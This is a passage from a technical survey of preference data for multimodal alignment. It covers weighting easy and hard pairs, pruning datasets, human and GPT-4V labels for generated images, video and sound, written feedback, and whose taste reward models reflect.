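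*DAMA* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also raises $\beta$ for easy pairs, which it identifies by comparing each sentence with the image. It further adjusts $\beta$ according to how far the policy has already separated the answers in each batch, leaving out extreme pairs. Zhang and colleagues had tried a similar signal from the policy, but it didn't work for them, perhaps because their data was ranked by people and contained little noise. DAMA cut LLaVA 1.5-7B's hallucinations on Object HalBench by 90%, but it trained on RLAIF-V's data, and unweighted training on similar pairs had already cut them by about 80%.

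No experiment compares the two approaches on the same pairs, but differences in how the answers were produced could explain the results so far. MM-RLHF's answers come from strong models and are often close in quality, so a wide margin suggests that the label is reliable. DA-DPO's rejected answers come from inserted errors and weakened images, so many pairs are obvious and the policy can overfit to them. Evidence from text supports some caution about hard pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) trained models on 5,000 easy, medium or hard pairs, and ordinary DPO learned faster and produced better results with the easy ones. DPO can also lower the probability of both answers when they are nearly alike. The paper keeps the hard pairs but trains on them differently.

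*Aligning Medical Vision Language Models at the Capability Boundary* (2026) takes a middle course. If the model gets an item right a fraction $p$ of the time, its pair gets the weight

$$w(p) = 1 - 2\,|p - 0.5|$$

The weight is 1 when the model is right half the time, 0.2 when it is right 90% or 10% of the time, and 0 when it is always right or always wrong. It multiplies the loss and does not change $\beta$, so a higher weight increases the gradient throughout training.

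### How much data a builder can remove

Some datasets can lose most of their pairs without making the trained model worse. For text, *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) found that a well-chosen third of the pairs can train a better model than the full set. Selecting pairs with good answers and a wide gap in quality between them worked better than selecting by the gap alone, since a terrible answer and a merely bad one can also have a wide gap. *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) selected pairs by their gap and by the quality and variety of their prompts. The resulting image generators beat those trained on all the data, with under 1% of the computing time.

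The evidence for models that answer questions about images is more mixed. A reward model trained on DT2IT-MRM's 929,000 pairs reached 80.5% accuracy, against 75.2% for BaseReward, an earlier model trained on 2.8 million pairs. It would still be ahead, at about 79%, on the same base model as BaseReward. But the two datasets differ in content as well as size, and *DT2IT-MRM* reports that BaseReward's published scores are inconsistent. Wang, Zhou and colleagues found that ordinary DPO on VLFeedback pairs didn't improve steadily with more data. The extra pairs may have been redundant, or training with DPO may simply not have made use of the images in any of the pairs. In DA-DPO's experiments, deleting a tenth of the pairs lowered the SEED-Bench score by 7 points.

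*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* found that two reward models can get the same score on a reward benchmark and still differ in how well they judge hallucinations, so these benchmarks are a poor guide to how many pairs to remove. It is safer to compare policies trained on the full set, the reduced set, and a random subset the same size as the reduced set. Without the random subset, a builder can't tell whether the filter removed the right pairs or the dataset was larger than necessary.

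Whether a pair is bad may also depend on the model being trained. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) estimated how much individual text pairs helped or hurt a model on held-out data, and found that a pair that helps one model can harm another. Dataset publishers can therefore keep doubtful pairs and record each judge's verdict and the size of the gap between the two answers, so that each team can set its own cut-off.

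## Preferences over generated images, video and sound

In the datasets described so far, the two answers are almost always text. For image generators, the prompt is usually a sentence such as "a red bicycle leaning against a bakery", and the candidate answers are two pictures generated from it. Most image generators start from random noise and turn it into a picture step by step, so changing the random seed gives a new picture from the same prompt. Dataset makers also vary the model or the guidance scale, which controls how closely the generator follows the prompt.

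Errors in a generated image are harder to correct than errors in text. An annotator can change "three dogs" to "two dogs" in a description but can't easily redraw a hand with six fingers, so annotators compare images, score them or mark the errors instead. Taste also matters more, because two images may both show what the prompt asked for and people will still prefer one for its light or colours.

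### Votes on people's own prompts

For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web app where people generated pictures from their own prompts. The user saw two pictures and chose one or called a tie. The app then replaced the rejected picture with a new one, and the user voted again. Without ties, 15 votes on a prompt involve only 16 pictures, and a picture that keeps winning appears in many pairs. The version of the dataset used in their experiments has 583,747 training votes on 37,523 prompts. They gave less weight to votes on prompts that had more votes. The second version of the dataset has 851,293 pairs on 58,960 prompts, according to *FestDPO* (2026).

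Many datasets of text answers drop ties, but Kirstain and colleagues trained on them. Their reward model, PickScore, is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on the votes. For a tie, the target is a 50% chance for each picture, and the loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-d) - \log 2$$

where $d$ is the gap between the two scores. The loss is zero when the scores are equal and 0.12 when they differ by one point, so a tie teaches the model to score the pictures alike.

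PickScore predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for the human annotators, who were friends and colleagues of the researchers. Guessing gets 56.8%, because the scoring gives half a point when either the user's choice or the prediction is a tie, but not both. Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's result superhuman, but on 500 test pairs the lead is 12 or 13 pairs, which could easily be chance. They had also tuned how readily PickScore predicts a tie, while the annotators had to decide for themselves when to call one.

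The low human score is more informative. A user has a picture in mind that the prompt only partly describes. Someone who types "a dragon" while planning a children's book may reject the more impressive picture because it is frightening, and an outside annotator can't know about the book.

Reward models for images can learn shortcuts, much as those for text learn to recognise length. Users usually preferred pictures made with a guidance scale of 9 to those made with a scale of 3, so a reward model can learn to recognise the look of strong guidance. PickScore sometimes chose the more attractive picture over the one that followed the prompt better.

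### Paid ranking, scoring and marking

For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected 137,000 comparisons from expert annotators instead of users. The prompts and pictures came from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts people had typed into the image generator Stable Diffusion and the pictures it produced. Under the annotation guide, the experts annotate the prompt, rate each picture, and then rank the pictures.

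The HPS (Human Preference Score) series shows how such collections grew. The first version has 98,000 pictures and 25,205 choices from a Discord community. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) attributes these figures to the second version, but that is a different and much larger set. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) describes 107,515 training groups of four pictures, with each group ranked by one annotator. Each ranking gives six pairs, for a total of 645,090 comparisons. Ten annotators ranked each of the 400 test groups, which adds 153,000 comparisons.

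*HPSv3* (2025) describes the third version of the dataset, which has 1.17 million comparisons. To become annotators, applicants had to match the verdicts of 20 professional artists on at least 16 of 20 pairs. An applicant who generally agreed with the artists on 80% of pairs would have only a 63% chance of passing, and one who guessed would almost never pass. Between 9 and 19 annotators then judged each pair, except for images from the generator Midjourney, whose labels came from its users on Discord.

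Only pairs with an "inter-annotator confidence" above 95% were used for training. If this confidence is the share of votes, the vote had to be unanimous, since even 18 out of 19 is 94.7%. A pair on which 90% of people prefer the same picture would then be kept 39% of the time with nine annotators and 14% of the time with 19. Such a rule gives clean labels, but the reward model is trained on few of the pairs on which tastes differ.

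Annotators can also show where a picture goes wrong. *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) introduces RichHF-18K, a dataset whose annotators clicked on distorted areas and on areas that didn't match the prompt. Each click marks a disc with a radius of one twentieth of the picture's height, which covers about 0.8% of a square picture. A few clicks are enough to cover a bad hand, but a wrong background would take dozens. The annotators also marked the words in the prompt that the picture didn't match, and scored each picture from 1 to 5 on plausibility, match with the prompt, aesthetics and overall quality.

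These marks are the closest equivalent to RLHF-V's corrected phrases, though they identify the fault without supplying a repaired picture.

### GPT-4V as the annotator

Wu, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation*, used GPT-4V to score generated images. Their dataset, VisionPrefer, has 179,000 prompts and 1.2 million comparisons. Enthusiasts wrote most of the prompts in DiffusionDB, and about 15% of the prompts name one artist, Greg Rutkowski. The researchers therefore had a model rewrite prompts as single plain sentences with fewer style words, and kept both versions.

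Randomly chosen generators made four pictures for each prompt. GPT-4V scored each picture on how well it followed the prompt, aesthetics, fidelity (whether objects have their proper shape) and harmlessness, and explained its scores in writing. The average of the four scores determined the ranking. In a test on 1,500 samples from two datasets of human preferences, GPT-4V's scores matched people's choices more often than its direct rankings did.

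The researchers trained a reward model, VP-Score, on these labels and tested it on human choices from three other datasets:

| Reward model | Labels from | ImageReward's test | HPS v2's test | Pick-a-Pic's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Experts | 65.1% | 74.0% | 61.1% |
| HPS v2 | Experts | 65.7% | 83.3% | 67.4% |
| PickScore | Users | 62.9% | 79.8% | 70.5% |
| VP-Score | GPT-4V | 66.3% | 79.4% | 67.1% |
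| Aesthetic predictor | No access to the prompt | 57.4% | 76.8% | 56.8% |

HPS v2 and PickScore each score highest on the test set from their own dataset. VP-Score, which has no such advantage, still comes within four points of the best result on every test. So GPT-4V's labels were about as useful as human labels for predicting the choices of people in general.

The last row shows that a scorer that never reads the prompt was right on 76.8% of HPS v2's test pairs, so most of those labels are predictable from how good the picture looks. The same problem arises when a reward model can pick the better text answer without seeing the image. HPS v2 compares nine generators and some real photographs, and large differences in quality between them may explain the scorer's high accuracy. On the other two tests, the same scorer was not much better than guessing.

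GPT-4V itself matched human choices on about 70% of pairs. Wu and colleagues compare this with human agreement rates of 65.3% for ImageReward and 78.1% for HPS, and conclude that GPT-4V is a qualified annotator. Its rate falls between the two, so GPT-4V looks better than a person when compared with ImageReward and worse when compared with HPS.

They also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DPO on VisionPrefer and on three human datasets. They report that the VisionPrefer model won or tied more than 50% of comparisons with each of the other models. This is a weak result, because a model that won 30% of comparisons, tied 25% and lost 45% would also pass 50%. The evidence for the harmlessness scores is clearer. After reinforcement learning with VP-Score, 4.4% of pictures from unsafe prompts set off a filter for sexual or otherwise inappropriate content, compared with 21.1% for HPS v2 and 22.3%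 for PickScore. The datasets behind HPS v2 and PickScore have no separate labels for harm.

### Video, sound and edited pictures

A video can fail in more ways than a picture. It may look sharp but move unnaturally, or move well but ignore the prompt. A single score can also favor videos with little motion, because they are less likely to show unnatural motion.

For *Reward Lightning* (2026), five professional annotators scored the videos in 64,390 pairs on motion, match with the prompt and visual quality, each on a scale from 1 to 3. A weighted total of these scores decided the winner. The researchers kept a pair only if at least one video scored 2 or more on all three, so that the model wouldn't learn to prefer the less bad of two failures. They also planted check pairs in 5% of the work and removed the data of any annotator who failed them.

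Other researchers discard comparisons that are hard to judge. *Through the PRISM* (2026) describes 26,391 training pairs from which its researchers filtered out those with a substantial trade-off, such as better motion but worse visual quality. *GenRM-Flow* (November 2026) uses 48,757 videos from ten generators, including Sora and Kling 3.0, and keeps 84,597 pairs after removing labels with low agreement. *SoliReward* (2025) gives the reason for such filters, which is that annotators add noise when they have to choose between two videos that are about equally good. But a reward model trained without trade-offs gets little evidence of how people weigh motion against visual quality, and generating video often involves trading one for the other.

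*VA-Judger* (2026), which covers video with sound, uses easy and hard pairs for different purposes. The researchers compared outputs from different generators to get 4,390 easy pairs, which teach the judge model the format of the task. For the hard pairs, they ran one generator twice with different seeds, which gave 9,146 candidate pairs before human labelling. They argue that a judge trained only on easy pairs would learn to recognise generators by superficial features, and that one trained only on near-ties might never learn to judge consistently.

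As generators improve, the visible flaws that older datasets recorded become rarer. *FIRM-Video* (2026) has about 90,000 annotations on 29,348 videos from more than 20 generators. Scores for perceptual quality cluster near the top, while scores for instruction following and consistency with how the world works vary widely. Half of the videos last 3.3 seconds or less, so the dataset contains little evidence about stories or long scenes.

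For image editing, the prompt is a picture and an instruction such as "make the car red". The annotator has to check that the edit happened and that nothing else changed. An editor can meet one aim without the other, since returning the original picture preserves everything and repainting the whole street may still make the car red. *EditHF-1M* (2026) therefore has separate human scores for quality, following the instruction and preserving the rest, on over a million edited pictures. *EditReward* (2025) has 200,000 manually labelled pairs.

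*Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026) adds 2,251 pairs for testing reward models. It introduces randomness into the generation process to imitate the pictures a reward model would judge during reinforcement learning.

### Written feedback in Align-Anything

In *Align Anything*, Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tried to cover text, images, video and sound in one dataset of 200,000 annotated items. They took prompts from 24 existing datasets, had multimodal models adapt them, and collected answers from 27 models. The eight tasks range from answering questions about a recording to generating a video.

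Annotators scored each answer from 0 to 3 on several dimensions. Three applied to every task, namely following the prompt, obeying the logic or physics of the scene, and giving rich information. Annotators also scored generated videos for smooth transitions, coherent content and natural motion, and gave recordings one score for steady tone and rhythm. GPT-4o helped annotate text and images, and Gemini 1.5 Pro helped with video and sound.

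Each answer also has written feedback in two parts: a critique of its strengths and weaknesses, and suggestions for improving it. To find out whether this helps, Ji and colleagues took 100 pairs from each task and had ten annotators compare the answers. These are the agreement rates:

| Input | Output | Choice only | With written feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | 73.2% ± 2.1 | 74.1% ± 1.2 |
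| Text and image | Text | 62.5% ± 7.3 | 70.5% ± 3.4 |
| Text | Image | 63.2% ± 6.3 | 69.2% ± 2.2 |
| Text and image | Text and image | 62.7% ± 7.7 | 68.3% ± 2.1 |
| Text and video | Text | 62.1% ± 5.7 | 67.2% ± 1.8 |
| Text | Video | 60.8% ± 4.6 | 65.8% ± 1.2 |
| Text and sound | Text | 61.8% ± 6.9 | 68.6% ± 2.4 |
| Text | Sound | 58.7% ± 5.8 | 64.3% ± 1.7 |

Agreement drops by at least 10 points when anything other than text is involved, but the table shows no steady further decline with each added medium. The seven lower figures in the "choice only" column lie within 4.5 points of each other, and most have a margin of error wider than that. Generated sound has the lowest agreement in both columns and generated video the second lowest, which is consistent with people judging these more by taste or finding them harder to inspect.

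Written feedback raised agreement by 5 to 8 points on every task except pure text, where it made almost no difference. The labels may not have become more accurate, though. If annotators read the same critique before choosing, it would steer them all towards the same flaw, even if another mattered more. The paper also describes these figures both as agreement between people and as the dataset's consistency with people's preferences, which are different things.

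The feedback can also be used to make preference pairs, which partly solves the problem that people can't rewrite an image as they can text. Ji and colleagues trained a model to write feedback, gave its comments to the policy and had the policy answer again. They used the new answer as the chosen one and the original as the rejected one.

They then trained Chameleon-7B, which generates both text and images, with DPO. Its average ImageReward score rose from −0.80 to −0.65 with ordinary preference pairs and to −0.46 with the pairs made from feedback. The two methods were nearly equal on HPS v2, where the score rose from 25.19 to 25.56 and 25.62 respectively. The feedback model had to be trained. Revised pictures won 56.9% of comparisons with the originals when the feedback came from the trained model, but only 33.4% when it came from the untrained policy that had made the pictures.

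The paper's headline figure is an average improvement 5.83 times that of ordinary preference training. Ratios like this get large when the baseline gains little. For instance, on a video test, DPO gained 0.02 points with ordinary pairs and 0.28 with feedback, a factor of 14. The answers also come from different sources, since the policy generated both answers in the feedback pairs, while the ordinary pairs contain answers from a range of models. On-policy answers often work better whatever the form of the label.

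In 2024, Ji and colleagues had to test each medium separately because no open model handled all of them. An and colleagues' May 2026 list includes several models that output text, images and video, and others that output text, images and sound, but none that outputs all four.

### Conversations that mix text and pictures

People often discover what they want only after seeing a first attempt. Someone might ask for a picture of a vase, then want the vase moved to the left. *INTERMT* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of preferences over such conversations. It has 15,604 opening questions, 52,600 conversations with an average of 5.33 pictures each, and 32,459 sets of human annotations.

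Models simulated the conversations, including the user's changes of mind. At each turn they wrote ten possible follow-up questions, of which one to three were kept, and then at least ten possible answers, of which two to four were kept. External tools generated, edited or looked up the pictures. Keeping two questions and three answers per turn gives $6^3 = 216$ different conversations after three turns, so the researchers pruned heavily. Thirty full-time human annotators then judged single turns on four dimensions, such as visual quality, and whole conversations on five, such as consistent style.

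On this data, AI judges agreed with people about 60% of the time on single turns and less often on whole conversations. When Chen and colleagues had five models choose between two turns or two conversations, average accuracy was between 50% and 55%, barely above chance, and asking the models for reasons didn't help consistently. The judges' scores for visual quality correlated only weakly with people's (0.02 to 0.13). Chen and colleagues advise against replacing human annotators with AI judges for this kind of data.

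The judges were models from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the advice may be out of date. Gemini 3 Pro did much better on the clear-cut pairs of generated images in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, but that benchmark doesn't test long conversations.

### Whose taste the labels record

Reward models that score pictures for everyone can be trained on labels from unrepresentative groups. Kirstain and colleagues found Pick-a-Pic's users through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit, so the votes come from people who already enjoyed making pictures with AI. The third version of HPS uses labels only from annotators who mostly agree with a group of artists. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their 45 annotators aren't diverse enough to represent people's preferences, and plan to recruit a more varied group.

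Cahyawijaya, Limkonchotiwat and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropogenic Regional Adaptation in Multimodal Vision-Language Model*, checked four of these models against people's ratings from SEA-VL, a collection of images about Southeast Asian cultures. They drew 500 random pairs in which one image had a higher average human rating, and counted how often each reward model also scored that image higher:

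| Reward model | Agreement with the human ratings |
|---|---|
| HPS v2 | 38.4% |
| ImageReward | 39.4% |
| UnifiedReward | 44.2% |
| VisionReward | 46.6% |

All four are below the 50% expected from guessing. With 500 pairs, the margin of error is about 4 points, so VisionReward may be no worse than chance. The other three tended to pick the image people had rated lower.

The test's weakness is that it paired images at random, apparently without requiring them to share a prompt. Reward models learn from comparisons within a prompt, so their scores for a temple and a bowl of noodles aren't necessarily comparable. That alone should push the results towards 50%, not below it, so something about the images that people rated highly must have lowered the reward models' scores. Perhaps the reward models scored polished pictures higher, while the raters preferred culturally accurate ones. Showing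 that region is the reason would require raters from elsewhere to judge the same images.

Cahyawijaya and colleagues still used UnifiedReward to filter their training data, because it runs faster than VisionReward. Their fine-tuned image generator then scored 1.43 out of 3 for cultural correctness in a human evaluation, slightly below the original model's 1.49. Averaging the two models' weights, with a quarter from the fine-tuned one, raised the score to 1.57. They didn't train a generator on unfiltered images, so we don't know whether the filter helped or hurt.

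Some of these differences can be measured if a dataset records who cast each vote. Pick-a-Pic includes anonymous user identifiers, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses them to fit a separate reward to each of the 631 people with the most votes, holding back 50 pairs per person for testing. The identifiers link votes by the same person but don't include that person's location or age.

To find out whether groups differ in their preferences, a dataset maker has to recruit raters from each group, show every group the same pairs, and store each rater's group with the vote. If two raters from the same region agree on 75% of pairs and two from different regions agree on 65%, the 10-point gap is a difference in taste between regions, and more votes from either region won't remove it. If both figures are 65%, the disagreement is between individuals, and a more varied set of annotators would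 barely change the labels.
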